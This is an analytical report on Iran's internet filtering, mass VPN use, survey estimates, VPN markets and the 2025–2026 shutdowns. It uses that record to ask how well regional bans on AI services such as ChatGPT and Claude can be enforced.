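# VPN use under Iran's internet filtering and what it predicts for regional bans on AI models

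## How online services are blocked and how users get round the block

Iran's government blocks many of the world's most popular websites and apps, including YouTube, Instagram and Telegram, but most Iranian internet users open them anyway. Their main tool is the virtual private network (VPN), a service that carries a user's traffic in encrypted form to a server elsewhere, which sends it on. *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (Khanlari and Rahmati, 2026) cites a figure of more than 80% for the share of Iranians who use a VPN to reach blocked services. *Digital Control* (Lenz, Volpert and colleagues, 2026) dates Iran's filtering, the state's blocking of chosen sites, apps or protocols on networks inside its territory, to at least 2002, so there is a long record of how people respond to it.

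OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offer their services in some countries and not in others, and governments have begun to rule on who may use a given model. People and companies without access look for ways around these restrictions, as Iranians do with their government's filtering. This is called circumvention, and it includes VPNs, proxies (servers that forward requests under their own address), resellers and other workarounds. Whether Iran's record predicts how well AI bans will work depends a good deal on where the block sits between the user and the service.

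### The path of a request

Suppose a user types a question into a chatbot app on a phone, and the chatbot's servers are on another continent. *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) divides the systems that carry this request into endpoints (the phone and the server), the networks between them, and "rendezvous services", the directories that tell the phone where to find the server. Anyone who wants to block the request must control at least one of these, and usually controls only one or two. For example, an internet provider runs its network and the chatbot company runs its servers, but neither controls the other's part.

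To reach an online service, a phone must translate the service's name into a numerical IP address, which networks use to deliver traffic. It does this by asking a domain name system (DNS) server. The user's internet provider usually runs that server, and a government can order the provider to return a false address or none at all. Such a block is easy to impose, but users can get round it by switching to a different DNS server. Turkey blocked Twitter and YouTube this way for almost a week in March 2014. Hall, Aaron and colleagues report in *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* that the block was so easy to evade that Twitter grew more popular, until Turkish providers began blocking IP addresses as well.

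Address blocking happens one step later, when the request crosses the internet provider's equipment. The request travels in small packets, each of which must carry its destination address in readable form so that routers can deliver it. The provider can drop every packet bound for a listed address. Hall and colleagues rate this method as extremely effective, because the user then has to reach the service through another machine, but also as crude. Unrelated sites often share an address, large services use thousands of addresses, and a router's list runs out of room after a few thousand entries.

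For finer control, the provider can use deep packet inspection, which examines a packet's contents, size and timing as well as its address. Encryption hides most of the contents, but often not the opening message of a connection, which includes the name of the requested site. China, Iran and Turkey all filter on that name. Deep packet inspection is among the most resource-intensive methods a censor has. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) describes how censors limit its use by running a quick, shallow check on all traffic and a slow, thorough one on whatever looks suspicious.

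Most filters block only what is on a list. An allowlist blocks everything except what the operator has approved. In 2020 Iran deployed one for protocols, the formats computers use to exchange data. It let three common protocols through and cut any connection it could not identify. An allowlist is much harder to circumvent than an ordinary filter, because a new tool is blocked from the start and its makers have to disguise its traffic as something approved. It also disrupts ordinary users much more, because it blocks legitimate traffic that the operator hasn't approved.

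A request that gets through all this reaches the service, which can also refuse it. The server receives the IP address the request came from, and the company can look it up in a geolocation database, which gives each range of IP addresses one predicted location. Granting or refusing service on this basis is called geofencing. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) tested four such databases against 37,302 observations with known locations in 175 countries. The median error was 179 to 207 km on mobile networks and 3 to 16 km on fixed ones. But a national ban depends only on the country, and the databases put fewer than 1% of observations in the wrong one. These country errors came in clusters. For example, two of the databases placed the same 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States. The study also excluded addresses that looked like VPNs, and its results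 show how well a database locates an address, not a person who may be using that address from far away.

A service that requires an account can also ask for a phone number, payment card or identity document, each of which is tied to a country. OpenAI requires a phone check when an account creates its first key for the application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model and receive answers. In *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, OpenAI warns that it will block anyone who pays with a method from outside its list of supported countries. It publishes no list of excluded places, and the API is unavailable in any country not on the supported list. Identity documents are the most intrusive check. In October 2026, users complained that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified themselves with Russian documents,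 according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026).

After a user logs in, the company can still check the times and volume of use, the addresses the account connects from and, for a chatbot, the text of every question. An account that moves between continents within an hour, or is in use around the clock, does not look like one person's. Signs of an earlier location can also remain after a user moves. OpenAI tells travellers that they may still get an unsupported-country error after returning home, and advises them to clear their browser's stored data.

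### What a VPN changes

A VPN sends all of the user's traffic through an encrypted connection to the VPN company's server. This hides the traffic's destination from the local network and its origin from the service.

| Control point | Effect of a VPN |
|---|---|
| Domain name lookup | The lookup normally travels inside the encrypted connection and bypasses the local DNS server |
| Internet provider's inspection | The provider finds only an encrypted connection to the VPN's server |
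| Service's reading of the IP address | The database returns the location of the VPN's server |
| Phone number, card, identity | None |
| Pattern of use after login | Little: the address changes, the behaviour stays the same |

Neither kind of concealment is complete. An internet provider that cannot tell where traffic is going may still be able to tell that it belongs to a VPN, and block it. Censors keep lists of known VPN servers, and VPN companies respond by moving to new addresses. Censors also look for patterns typical of VPN traffic. Wendzel and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gao and co-workers trained a classifier to tell VPN connections from ordinary web browsing by the lengths of the first six data-carrying packets. It was right 98.68% of the time on a test set, but on a national network even a 1% error rate would cut off many people doing ordinary things such as banking.

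Online services can also block VPN users themselves. Thousands of customers share a VPN company's addresses, which become known, and OpenAI lists VPN use among the things that can get a visitor blocked, whatever the country. Streaming companies appear to have blocked VPN users for years. *ICLab* (2019) describes a measurement project in which Netflix would not load through a VPN server in the United States, and the researchers suspected deliberate blocking. Geolocation errors can also be deliberate. According to *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026), some VPN companies advertise servers in countries where they have no equipment, and rely on database entries that give the wrong location for a machine.

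An Iranian who wants to watch YouTube mainly needs to hide the destination from the local network, because YouTube does not check viewers' nationality. Someone whom an AI company has excluded can reach the login page by changing their IP address, but they must still get past the checks in the bottom two rows of the table.

### Network blocks and provider blocks

A network block cuts the connection between the user and the service, and a state usually imposes it through internet providers. In a provider block, the service itself refuses to serve certain places, accounts or customers. The two can look identical to the user because the page fails to load in both cases.

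*Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (Afroz, Tschantz and colleagues, 2018) tested whether sites unavailable in a region were being blocked from the website's own side. The researchers requested 7,081 web addresses from 16 connections in Africa, Asia, Europe and the United States. They kept the sites that always worked in the US and never worked in the region under study, then traced the route to find which machine was blocking the request. In Pakistan 42 sites were unavailable, and the researchers had high confidence that 14 of them were blocked from the website's side. In Africa the figure was 13 out of 19. These are minimum counts because the researchers deliberately required strong evidence. The motives they could find were mostly commercial, such as fear of fraud and the cost of serving distant users. Some websites also block regions for legal reasons. *A Bestiary of Blocking*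 (Afroz, Javed and colleagues, 2018) looked at websites that shut out visitors from the European Union to avoid complying with its data protection rules.

The Pakistan study also distinguishes between who carries out a block and who orders it. A provider may block users by its own choice or on a government's instructions. The difference matters for politics and law, but it matters less to users trying to get in, who face the same login page either way.

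Network blocks and provider blocks burden different parties. A state that blocks a platform at the network pays for the equipment and staff, damages its own reputation, and cuts off some harmless traffic by mistake. The platform loses an audience but does none of the enforcing, and it generally has no reason to help because it wants the users. In a provider block, the company turns away its own customers. When Anthropic stopped selling to majority-Chinese-owned firms in September 2025, an executive acknowledged an effect on revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). A provider also has to run the checks and deal with legitimate customers who are caught by them. These burdens give it a motive that a ministry of censorship does not have to check less strictly than it could.

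Network blocks and provider blocks also differ in how much the enforcer can see. Under a network block, the internet provider knows which subscriber has opened an encrypted connection but not what is in it. The platform at the other end knows what the visitor is reading but has no interest in reporting it. Under a provider block, the company has the account, the card and the conversation in its own records, and may lack only the person's true location. It can also close an account months after letting the user in, and the user then loses whatever they have paid for and stored there. An Iranian whose VPN fails has still watched the videos it gave access to, and can try another VPN. However, a company's harshest penalty is usually to stop doing business with someone, whereas a state has police and courts.

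Barnes and colleagues argue that the best way to block a service is to disable it at the server. They say network blocks weaken over time because they give people a standing reason to build better tunnels, which also become easier to use. They cite research on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, in which blocking had no lasting effect on the number of people downloading illegally. Their advice is sound when a service is to be shut down for everyone. A regional ban is harder because the server must keep working for most of the world while refusing the rest, and the ban can only be as good as the company's knowledge of which users to refuse.

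Apple's experience with Iran shows how users get round such a selective block. Khanlari and Rahmati explain that, because of US sanctions, Apple does not offer Iran as a country when someone registers an account, and it also checks the IP address. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal do not operate in Iran, and many online services cannot send a verification code to an Iranian phone. Some users try VPNs and foreign addresses. Others go to unofficial app stores, which hold Apple developer accounts and pass apps on to paying subscribers, so the subscribers never have to pass Apple's checks. Khanlari and Rahmati followed three of these stores for five and a half months and analysed 1,767 apps. The stores require new customers to have an Iranian phone number, an Iranian means of payment and an Iranian IP address. Apple often finds and revokes the stores' developer accounts. When it does, customers lose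 their apps and the store buys new accounts.

A block that some users get round may still reduce use of a service. Ukraine blocked major Russian platforms from 2017. Lenz and colleagues describe the result as friction, in that access took more effort and often required a VPN, and many users moved to Ukrainian or Western alternatives. Counting only the people who got round the block would miss those who stopped using the platforms.

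### The kinds of regional AI ban

Governments and companies close AI services to particular groups on several different grounds.

- Sanctions: the United States forbids American companies to supply services to Iran, directly or indirectly. A licence of September 2022 exempts tools for personal communication such as chat and email, but technology companies apply it inconsistently, and an AI company would have to show that its product fits.
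- A company's own policy: in Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the company barred firms more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it does not serve, such as China. The rule applies wherever the firm operates.
- A regulator's order: in March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT there for about a month.
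- An export control: a US order of June 2026 required that foreign nationals lose access to two Claude models.
- Market regulation: since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market, as The Next Web reported that month.

All of these restrictions rely on the company that runs the model, whereas Iran's filter works mainly through internet providers. They differ in what makes a person ineligible, and a VPN can hide only some of those things. Italy's order depended on the user's location, which a VPN can disguise. Anthropic's rule depends on who owns the customer, so a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore passes any geolocation check without hiding anything. Under a rule about nationality, a foreign national in Chicago already has an American IP address, and the AI company will not know the person's nationality unless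 it asks.

Iranians face both kinds of block, because their government filters foreign services and American companies refuse Iranian users. Mass VPN use grew mainly in response to the government's filter, and the platforms it blocked were willing to serve Iranians. Some of what happened in Iran may follow from strong demand alone, in which case it would recur under any ban. The rest may have needed a willing platform. Which of Iran's results depend on whether the government or the company does the blocking?

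## Iran's everyday filtering and the spread of VPNs

Besides YouTube, Instagram and Telegram, Iran has blocked Twitter, Facebook, WhatsApp and Reddit, along with the news sites of CNN, Fox News, the BBC and Deutsche Welle, according to a 2023 article from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The government has since unblocked WhatsApp. Khanlari and Rahmati cite a count in which 49 of the world's 100 most popular websites did not open in Iran, more than in any country except China.

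The full blocklist is far longer. *IRBlock* (Tai, Sengottuvelavan and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 500 million domains in December 2024 and January 2025 and found that Iran blocked 3.3 million of them. About half fell under blanket rules that cover every address with a given ending, such as .porn or Israel's .il. Some of these rules are hard to explain, such as the one covering .com.mx, which Mexican businesses use. Among the more popular blocked sites, 37% carried adult content, followed by entertainment and gambling, and news came eighth. But a handful of platforms probably accounts for most of the demand for VPNs.

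### How the filter works

Tai and colleagues could run these tests from abroad because Iran's filter treats traffic entering the country the same way as traffic leaving it. They sent requests for blocked sites to addresses inside Iran and recorded the forged replies.

If someone in Tehran tries to open the Human Rights Watch website on a phone, the filter drops the phone's DNS query before it reaches the server and sends back the false address of a block page hosted inside Iran. If the phone gets the right address some other way and the connection is unencrypted, the filter reads the site's name in the first data packet and returns a "forbidden" page. On an encrypted connection, it reads the name in the opening message and injects a packet that ends the connection.

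Another layer of filtering targets UDP, a way of sending packets without first setting up a connection. Many VPN protocols use UDP, as does QUIC, a newer web protocol that also encrypts the opening message. A censor would need a lot of computing power to decrypt that message for every connection, so it is easier to drop the traffic. Tai and colleagues found UDP blocking on about 5 million of Iran's 11 million addresses.

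Most of this filtering seems to happen at the border. Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, explain that one state-run company carries most of the traffic into and out of Iran, and that a research institute runs a smaller, separate gateway. Lange, Niere and colleagues (2025), in *I(ra)nconsistencies*, rented a server in Iran and another in Germany and traced where requests between them failed. Every block occurred at the last network node inside Iran. But they tested from only one connection and could not reproduce some blocks that other researchers had recorded, so different border nodes may filter differently.

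The filter is also uneven. Tai and colleagues found DNS blocking on 98% of addresses on the network of Iran's largest fixed-line operator, but on less than 1% on two big mobile networks, including Irancell's. They suggest that some networks have exemptions. Even so, Irancell's customers probably don't browse freely, since filtering cost the company 8 trillion rials (about $16 million), according to leaked data from the regulator described in the Stimson Center article. A test from outside the country may miss the equipment that filters mobile users. Tai and colleagues also found unfiltered addresses belonging to the president's website and to state-sponsored malware operations, and these exceptions look deliberate.

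A VPN gets past all these layers if the filter fails to recognise it, but it doesn't help when the state controls the site's address. In July 2026 the popular sports site Football 360 went offline minutes before a live broadcast. According to Filterwatch's *A Fraying Connection* (2026), the registry for Iran's .ir domain names had suspended the site's address for everyone, with or without a VPN. Filterwatch, a project that monitors Iran's internet controls, calls this a new form of censorship. It works only on sites whose domain names Iran administers, so the government cannot block YouTube this way.

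### A ban with no penalty

In 1998 Ali Khamenei, then Iran's Supreme Leader, ruled that only certain government institutions could authorise access to the global internet. *Tightening the Net* (2024), a briefing by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, traces Iran's internet controls from that ruling onward. In 2012 Khamenei created the Supreme Council of Cyberspace to set internet policy. Of its 27 members, he appointed nine directly, and another seven came from institutions under his supervision. In May 2023 parliament barred the administrative court from reviewing the council's decrees.

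The judiciary ordered Telegram blocked in 2018, and the government blocked Instagram and WhatsApp after the protests of autumn 2022. These were the most important blocks, and each gave millions of people a reason to find a VPN, but it was unclear whether they could legally use one. When the head of Iran's cyber police announced a crackdown on VPNs, Index on Censorship's *Iran to crackdown on usage of VPNs* (2012) described them as illegal for citizens. Global Voices has reported that Iran's list of computer crimes includes distributing circumvention tools or instructions for using them.

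Filterwatch's *The use of VPNs is prohibited, but not criminalized* (2024) argues that neither using nor selling a VPN was ever a crime. Prosecutors who wanted to act against VPNs relied on two articles of the penal code. Article 729 punishes unauthorised access to systems protected by security measures, but a filtered public website isn't protected in that sense. Article 753 punishes trade in tools made solely for committing cybercrimes, and opening a filtered site is not a cybercrime. The judiciary's legal department reached the same view in advisory opinions of 2013 and 2022. Mohammad-Javad Azari Jahromi, communications minister in 2019, gave parliament this reason when it asked why his ministry did not act against VPN sellers.

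The council approved an explicit ban in November 2023 and published it on 19 February 2024. Clause 6 of its decree prohibits VPNs except where the law permits them. It sets no punishment, and under Article 2 of the penal code an act is a crime only if the law sets a punishment for it. Filterwatch adds that the constitution gives only parliament the power to make laws, although in practice the council's decrees are treated much like laws.

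Even so, the public reaction was strong enough to make officials retreat. On 20 February the council's secretary, Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, regretted the rise in VPN use and said the council was looking for ways to deal with it. A day later he said the clause was aimed at government agencies and "not the people". According to ARTICLE 19, the government's spokesman called the timing of the announcement a mistake, but the council never amended the clause. The authorities had also tried offering legal VPNs, which gave people access according to their needs if they registered with their personal details. Most users rejected the scheme, partly because they feared surveillance.

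In practice, the state acted against the tools more than against their users. Filterwatch's *Targeted VPN Protocol Disruption Following New Legislation* (2024) draws on VPN developers and network data to describe deliberate disruption of Shadowsocks and other circumvention protocols from mid-December 2023 to the end of February 2024. Filterwatch's *The New Supreme Council of Cyberspace Resolution Aims to Intensify Information Controls* (2025) reports that, about a year later, a draft resolution from the council included tighter VPN bans and state-approved clones of foreign apps. Baghishov's *Iranian Parliament approves investigation into countrywide anti-censorship tools* (2025) reports that in November 2025, nearly two years after the ban, 198 of the 223 lawmakers voting supported an inquiry whose subjects included illegal VPN sales.

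In July 2026 Iran's intelligence ministry warned that sending videos or information to media it classed as hostile could bring five to ten years in prison. Most people use a VPN for more ordinary things. For *Digital Iran Reloaded*, Cohoon (2025) interviewed 22 gamers in Tehran and collected 660 usable survey responses from others. Most of the interviewees did not regard getting round the filter as subversive or political. Some of their reasons for using a VPN had little to do with censorship, since a good one can also reduce the delay that makes an online game unplayable.

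### How many Iranians use VPNs

In 2012 the head of the cyber police estimated that 20 to 30% of Iranians used VPNs to reach restricted content. Recent surveys put the share of internet users who use VPNs at 74% to 80%. The three surveys below have the clearest methods.

| | Parliamentary research centre | ISPA, 2025 | ISPA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2024 | June 2025 | 15–21 June 2026 |
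| Commissioned by | The centre's own survey | Tehran E-Commerce Association | Communications ministry |
| Interviews | 1,100 by telephone, 914 answers on VPNs | 1,203 by telephone | 4,060 in person |
| Use a VPN or similar tool | 79.7% | 78.6% | 74.4% |
| Free tools | 49.4% | 63.4% | Not reported |
| Paid tools | 30.3% | 15.2% | Not reported |

GIPI's *Only 19% of Internet users in Iran do not use VPNs* gives the parliamentary centre's question as "What type of VPN do you currently use?" This wording presumes that the person uses one, which may have slightly raised the reported share of VPN users, though 18.9% still answered that they did not. Most of the 186 people who gave no answer (17% of the sample) probably did not use the internet. The head of a state research institute has said that about 23% of Iranians over 15 do not use it.

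ISPA, the Iranian Students Polling Agency, surveyed people aged 15 and over in towns and villages. Filterwatch's *A Fraying Connection* compares its two polls and reports a fall of 4.2 points between them. Some of that could be chance. If 23% of each sample was offline, the percentages rest on about 926 internet users in 2025 and 3,126 in 2026. For simple random samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is:

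1.96 × √(0.786 × 0.214 / 926 + 0.744 × 0.256 / 3,126) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points.

By this calculation, chance alone would not usually produce a fall this large, and the true fall would be between about 1 and 7 points. The 2026 result may be less precise than its sample size suggests, because in-person pollsters often interview several people in the same neighbourhood, and neighbours tend to be alike. But even if this doubled the variance of the 2026 poll, the margin of error would grow only to 3.4 points, still smaller than the fall.

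The change from telephone to in-person interviews causes a different problem, which a larger sample would not fix. In-person interviewers may reach older, poorer or more rural people who use the internet lightly and have less need of a VPN. People may also be less willing to admit face to face that they use a prohibited tool, especially in a survey for a government ministry. Either effect could lower the 2026 figure even if nobody had stopped using a VPN. Filterwatch suggests a third explanation, that free tools had stopped working for some users and repeated failures had worn others out. This is plausible because the second survey took place soon after a long shutdown, but it can't be separated from the change in method using these two polls alone.

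Press reports often give higher figures. Iran International's *81% of Iranian internet users bypass censorship with VPNs* (2025) covers the parliamentary survey. Its 81% matches 100% minus the 18.9% who said they used no VPN, a calculation that counts people who gave some other answer as users. The article also describes the percentages for free and paid VPNs as shares of VPN users, although they are shares of everyone who answered.

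TechRadar's *Nearly 90% of Iranians now use a VPN to bypass internet censorship* shows a larger gap. It quotes an official of the Tehran E-Commerce Association, who said in August 2025 that 86% of the general public and 93% of young people used VPNs. Two months earlier, an ISPA poll commissioned by the same association had found 78.6%. The association is a not-for-profit body, and Payande's *Censorship and Sanctions Impacting Iran's Internet, Report* notes that an earlier report by the association combined network measurements with survey data. TechRadar doesn't give the sample or question behind the higher figures, so the reason for the difference is unknown. The higher figures must at least refer to internet users, because 86% of the public cannot be using VPNs if 23% of people over 15 are offline.

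A state poll can yield the same 86%. According to Iran International's *Iranians fed up with heavily censored internet, state poll finds* (2025), the Research Institute of Cyberspace found that 14% of users had no VPN, 10% kept one on almost always and 53% switched one on for specific tasks. These answers add up to only 77%, so the share using VPNs could be anywhere from 63% to 86%. The missing 23% equals the share of people the institute counted as offline. If those people account for the gap, about 82% of internet users had a VPN, close to the other surveys' results.

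How pollsters find their respondents also affects estimates of circumvention tool use. In *Iranians' Attitudes Toward Media 2023*, Maleki (2023) thanks the teams behind Psiphon and Lantern, two such tools, for helping to distribute an online survey. This is a good way to reach Iranians who would not speak freely on the telephone, but a poor way to measure how many people use circumvention tools, because many who see the invitation already have one.

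Traffic data provide evidence of VPN use that doesn't depend on surveys. A parliamentary commission reported in August 2023 that the share of international traffic whose protocol the filter could not identify had grown fivefold in a year. The increase came after the government blocked Instagram and WhatsApp, and the filter would be unable to identify disguised VPN traffic. The commission also estimated that 64% of users had VPNs, which is lower than the recent surveys found.

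### What VPNs cost and who sells them

Most Iranians who use a VPN use a free one. The parliamentary centre found that 30.3% of those who answered paid for theirs, and a think tank at Sharif University put the share at around 30% in 2024. ISPA found about half that share, 15.2%, in 2025. Total use barely changed over the six months in which the paid share fell, so the drop looks more like a difference in how the surveys counted people with both free and paid tools than a real change in behaviour.

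ISPA also asked how much people spent. The two years are hard to compare because the 2025 percentages are shares of those who paid, while the 2026 ones appear to be shares of all users. The middle column below converts the 2025 figures to shares of all users.

| Monthly spending | 2025, share of payers | 2025, share of users | 2026, share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200,000 tomans | 56.7% | 8.6% | Included in next row |
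| 200,000–500,000 tomans | 18.3% | 2.8% | 18.2% for everything under 500,000 |
| 500,000–1 million tomans | 2.5% | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| Over 1 million tomans | Not reported | Not reported | 6.0% |

At Filterwatch's exchange rate, 200,000 tomans is about $1.05 and 1 million is about $5.30. In 2026, 12.3% of users spent more than 500,000 tomans a month. The 2025 figures don't account for 22.5% of payers, but even if all of them spent more than 500,000, they would have made up only 3.8% of users. Spending therefore seems to have risen a good deal, although inflation accounts for some of the increase.

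Estimates of the VPN market's size differ by more than a factor of ten. The advertising company Yektanet put 2022 sales at 2.5 to 3 trillion tomans (25 to 30 trillion rials). In April of that year, a member of parliament claimed a figure of more than 50 trillion tomans, about $1 billion, according to Ameneh Dehshiri, an Iranian lawyer who writes on digital rights. The higher figure is hard to believe. Iran has about 50 million internet users over 15, and if 30% of them paid for VPNs, each would have had to spend around 280,000 tomans a month to reach that total. More than half of paying users spent less than 200,000 in 2025, even though the toman was worth much less by then.

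In August 2026, the Turkish news agency Anadolu reported that Mohammad Jafar Ghaempanah, an Iranian vice-president, had estimated VPN spending at about 12 trillion tomans ($64 million) a year. This may be too low. If 6% of 50 million users spend at least 1 million tomans a month, those 3 million people alone spend at least 36 trillion tomans a year. Either his figure covers only part of the market, or the survey's 6% refers to a smaller group than all internet users. A cautious estimate is that Iranians spend tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year on VPNs.

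Many Iranians suspect that officials take some of this money. According to the Stimson Center article, people or institutions connected to the regime own many of the VPNs, and sellers advertise on unblocked websites, some with .ir addresses, and take payment through government banks. As minister, Jahromi sent the judiciary a list of 28 companies that sold VPNs, but nothing seems to have come of it. A former head of cyberspace at the attorney general's office said the communications and intelligence ministries held much of the technical information about the sellers.

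This shows that the state could find the sellers if it wanted to, but not who profits. The lack of prosecutions may also have a more innocent explanation, since selling VPNs was not a crime. In a leaked 2017 letter, the intelligence ministry allegedly complained that courts had acquitted sellers because of this loophole, though Filterwatch could not verify the letter. Ghaempanah said that the government did not know who received the money, only that the communications ministry and network operators did not. If some officials do profit, they have a reason to keep the filter in place and to let people pay to get round it.

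The operators of free tools may also collect users' data or infect their phones, and Dehshiri describes how one infected device can let an attacker into an employer's network. US sanctions make this worse by restricting access to safer foreign products. People who can't afford a reliable VPN are more exposed to these risks and lose their connection more often.

### Why people stay on foreign platforms

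The government has spent years promoting Iranian alternatives such as the messaging apps Rubika and Soroush. In ISPA's 2026 survey, 71.5% of users still used foreign social platforms, alone or alongside domestic ones, and 24% used only domestic ones. Users spent an average of 2 hours 5 minutes a day on foreign platforms and 1 hour 37 minutes on domestic ones. Filterwatch's *Breaking Digital Barriers* (2024) describes an earlier ISPA poll in which Telegram, WhatsApp, Instagram and YouTube remained widely used among college students, even though internet companies charged more than double for foreign traffic.

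Filterwatch concludes that the push towards domestic platforms has failed. That is true of the majority, but blocking may have moved a substantial minority, much as Ukraine's block moved people off Russian platforms. The 24% may include people who turned to Iranian apps during shutdowns and will return to foreign ones later. Another ISPA poll, reported in Iran International's *Less than two percent of Iranians use only domestic social media*, found that only 1.8% of Iranians used domestic social media alone. The two polls may have asked different questions or surveyed different groups, so the gap between them does not show how many people the filter has moved.

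Social platforms are unusually hard to leave because their value depends on who else uses them. Someone whose relatives share a Telegram group gains little from joining Soroush alone. Even if every member of the group would be just as happy on Soroush, each has a reason to wait until the others have moved. A VPN lets them all stay on Telegram, and each person can get one without persuading anyone else. Businesses also have a reason to stay on the platforms their customers use. The Tehran E-Commerce Association estimates that 700,000 small businesses operate on Instagram and that at least a million jobs depend on it.

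Some of the government's measures take account of this. According to ARTICLE 19, the 2024 decree required three ministries to move half of all content producers to domestic platforms within six months, presumably so that their followers would come too. Another plan pays creators from the revenue on domestic internet traffic. After blocking Telegram, the authorities also backed modified versions of the app that worked without a VPN. These versions let people keep their contacts, but the intelligence ministry could monitor users and censor what they saw. The council later announced that it wanted similar versions of other foreign platforms, although most lack the open interface that made this possible with Telegram.

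Distrust also keeps people away from Iranian apps. ARTICLE 19 reports that the authorities used a food delivery app to locate and arrest activists during the 2022 protests. Someone choosing between a foreign platform and a domestic one may weigh the price of a VPN against the risk that the state will read their messages. Unlike someone leaving a messaging app, a person can switch AI chatbots without losing touch with anyone.

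### The security argument, from both sides

Iran's leaders justify filtering mainly as a defence against foreign enemies. In a 2015 decree, Khamenei called for protecting the country's cyberspace against "the intrusion and encroachment of foreigners", and Aghamiri's appointment in 2023 came with instructions to counter the enemy's "cultural invasions". The government also gave a military reason for its restrictions during the June 2025 war, saying they were meant to deter Israeli cyberattacks. In July 2026 the communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, described the internet as a battlefield for "cognitive warfare".

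Within weeks, two of his more senior colleagues described the security problems that mass VPN use had created. Ghaempanah said in August, citing reports by security officials, that VPNs made infiltration and spying easier for the enemy. According to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az, the first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, said in September that filtering was ineffective and undermined Iran's dominance in security, and that the country had felt the consequences in its recent wars.

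Under the filter, about three-quarters of Iranian internet users have tools that hide their destinations from the local network, and spies can use the same tools without standing out. Without the filter, most Iranians would connect to Instagram directly, and the state could at least see that they were doing so. Much of the VPN traffic passes through free services whose owners nobody in Tehran can identify. According to the Tehran E-Commerce Association, many people also leave their VPN on when they visit Iranian sites, so even some domestic browsing travels through a server abroad.

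Either man's warning could be used to support opposite policies. An official who believes that VPNs weaken the state's control could argue for unblocking the platforms so that fewer people need VPNs, or for making VPNs stop working, even if that means cutting most of the country off from the internet. The government cut people off during the wars and protests of 2025 and 2026.

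## Iran's shutdowns of 2025 and 2026: when VPNs stopped working

A VPN gets past Iran's everyday filter because the filter lets most foreign traffic through, so the user can usually reach some server abroad. In a shutdown, the government stops almost all traffic at the border, and the user may not be able to reach any server abroad. Iran did this three times in less than a year: during the war with Israel in June 2025, during nationwide protests in January 2026, and from the start of American and Israeli airstrikes in February 2026 until late May.

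### Three shutdowns

When Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, Anonymous, Niere and colleagues were already testing Iran's filter from a rented server inside the country. Their paper, *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown* (2026), reports that before the attack the filter blocked about 15% of the 9,000 popular domains they tried. In the days after it, the filter also dropped all QUIC traffic and about 97% of DNS queries sent over TCP, a less common way of looking up an address. The researchers lost contact with their server on the afternoon of 18 June. Iran's international traffic stayed close to zero for about two days, began to recover on 21 June and was roughly back to normal on 25 June, when the server answered again. The researchers suggest that early changes like these could warn of a future shutdown, though they had only one server.

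The January shutdown followed protests over the cost of living. Traffic began to collapse at 8 pm Tehran time on 8 January and had almost stopped a little over two hours later. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), by Georgia Tech's outage-monitoring project IODA, cites a report that the shutdown looked rushed. The shutdown also took down Iran's domestic network and the special SIM cards of privileged users, both of which had kept working in June. It coincided with a crackdown in which thousands of Iranians died.

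The third shutdown began on 28 February, within hours of the first airstrikes. Traffic fell to well under 1% of its previous level and began to return on 26 May.

Published figures for the length of each shutdown differ, mostly because their authors choose different end points.

| Shutdown | Reported length | What the traffic data support |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 2 days to 2 weeks | Near zero for about 2 days, reduced for 12 |
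| January 2026 | 10 to 24 days | Near zero for 13 days, lasting recovery after 19 |
| February to May 2026 | 87 or 88 days | 87 days and 5 hours |

Aceto and colleagues end their count of the January shutdown on the 18th, when monitors picked up the first faint signs of recovery, while Anonymous and colleagues continue theirs to 1 February. Cloudflare (2026), a US company that carries traffic for many websites, recorded brief returns on 21 and 25 January and a fuller recovery from the 27th. The best single estimate of the shutdown's length is therefore the 20 days in Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026).

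The figures of 2,093 hours and 88 days for the last shutdown are consistent. Zaikova's *Iran begins restoring internet access after record 2093-hour blackout* takes the number of hours from NetBlocks, another monitoring organisation. It is exactly the time from 07:00 UTC on 28 February to noon UTC on 26 May. Counting both the first and the last calendar day gives 88 days. Taking the two shutdowns of 2026 together, NIAC's *Iran's Two-Wave Internet Blackout* (2026) found that Iranians had meaningful access to the global internet on at most 25 to 30 of the year's first 118 days.

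### How Iran stayed on the map while its people were offline

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which IP addresses they can deliver traffic to. If a country's networks withdraw their announcements, the rest of the internet has no route to them. Egypt disconnected itself this way in January 2011, and Iran mainly used the same method in November 2019. The method is crude because it also cuts off the banks and ministries on those networks, and anyone who monitors routing can see it at once.

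In June 2025 Iran left its routes in place but dropped the traffic at the border. Monitors that looked only at routing would have noticed little, so the digital rights organisation Miaan Group called it a "stealth blackout". Iran used the same method in 2026. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) reports that about 98% of the country's ordinary (IPv4) address space was still in the global routing tables after 8 January, but almost nothing at those addresses responded. Iran did withdraw its routes for IPv6, the newer address system, but IPv6 normally carries less than 1% of the country's traffic.

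Iran may have kept its routes up mainly to keep some users online, rather than to hide the shutdown. Madory, an analyst at the network-monitoring company Kentik, points out that withdrawing a country's routes makes it unreachable for everyone. If the routes stay up, the country can use an allowlist to give chosen users full access and block everyone else.

Moving a VPN server to a new address gets past an ordinary filter for a while, but it doesn't get past an allowlist, because the new address isn't on it. The VPN traffic has to pass as something on the list or travel over the connection of someone who has permission.

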